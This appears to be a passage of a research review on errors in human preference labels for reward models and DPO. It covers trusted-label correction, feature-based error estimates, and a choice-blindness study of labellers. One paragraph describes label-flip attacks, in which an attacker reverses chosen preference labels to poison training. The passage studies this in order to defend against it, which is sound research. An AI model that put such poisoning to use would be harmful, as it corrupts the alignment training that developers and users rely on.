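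A small set of trusted labels can help correct for errors that are more common on some items than others. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept 5% of the original labels and added errors to the rest at rates that varied from item to item. Their method used the trusted labels to estimate each item's error rate. On one dataset, ordinary training did worse than always predicting the average. A model corrected for a single overall error rate explained 10% of the variation, and one corrected for separate rates explained 34%. On the safety dataset, the method still helped a reward model with 70 billion parameters, so large models can also benefit from correction.

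CleanRM scores single answers rather than pairs, so it would need changes to work on preference labels. The trusted labels would also need to come from people who had time to read the answers. A company buying 100,000 hurried labels might pay labellers by the hour for 5,000 careful ones, but if the careful labellers shared the hurried ones' preference for confident answers, the correction would not remove it.

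Some methods use features of the data to predict which labels are wrong. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates each label's chance of being wrong from features such as length, and it was more robust than DPO or general corrections when errors depended on the item. But the developer has to include the right feature. In Luo and colleagues' simulation of errors tied to an irrelevant feature, RW-DPO reduced the error in direction only from 0.591 to 0.566.

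A correction designed for random errors can worsen the effect of patterned ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tested methods against an attacker who chose which labels to reverse. One method that had worked well on random reversals lost its advantage. Another gave more weight to easy comparisons, which can strengthen the false signal if the attacker reversed those. Labellers who all use the same shortcut also make non-random errors, although they aren't attackers.

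Asking labellers to explain their choices may not expose bad labels either. In another of Wu's experiments, the 50 participants chose between two answers and then justified their choice. On some trials, Wu secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to point out the switch 91% of the time, and many praised the answer they had rejected.
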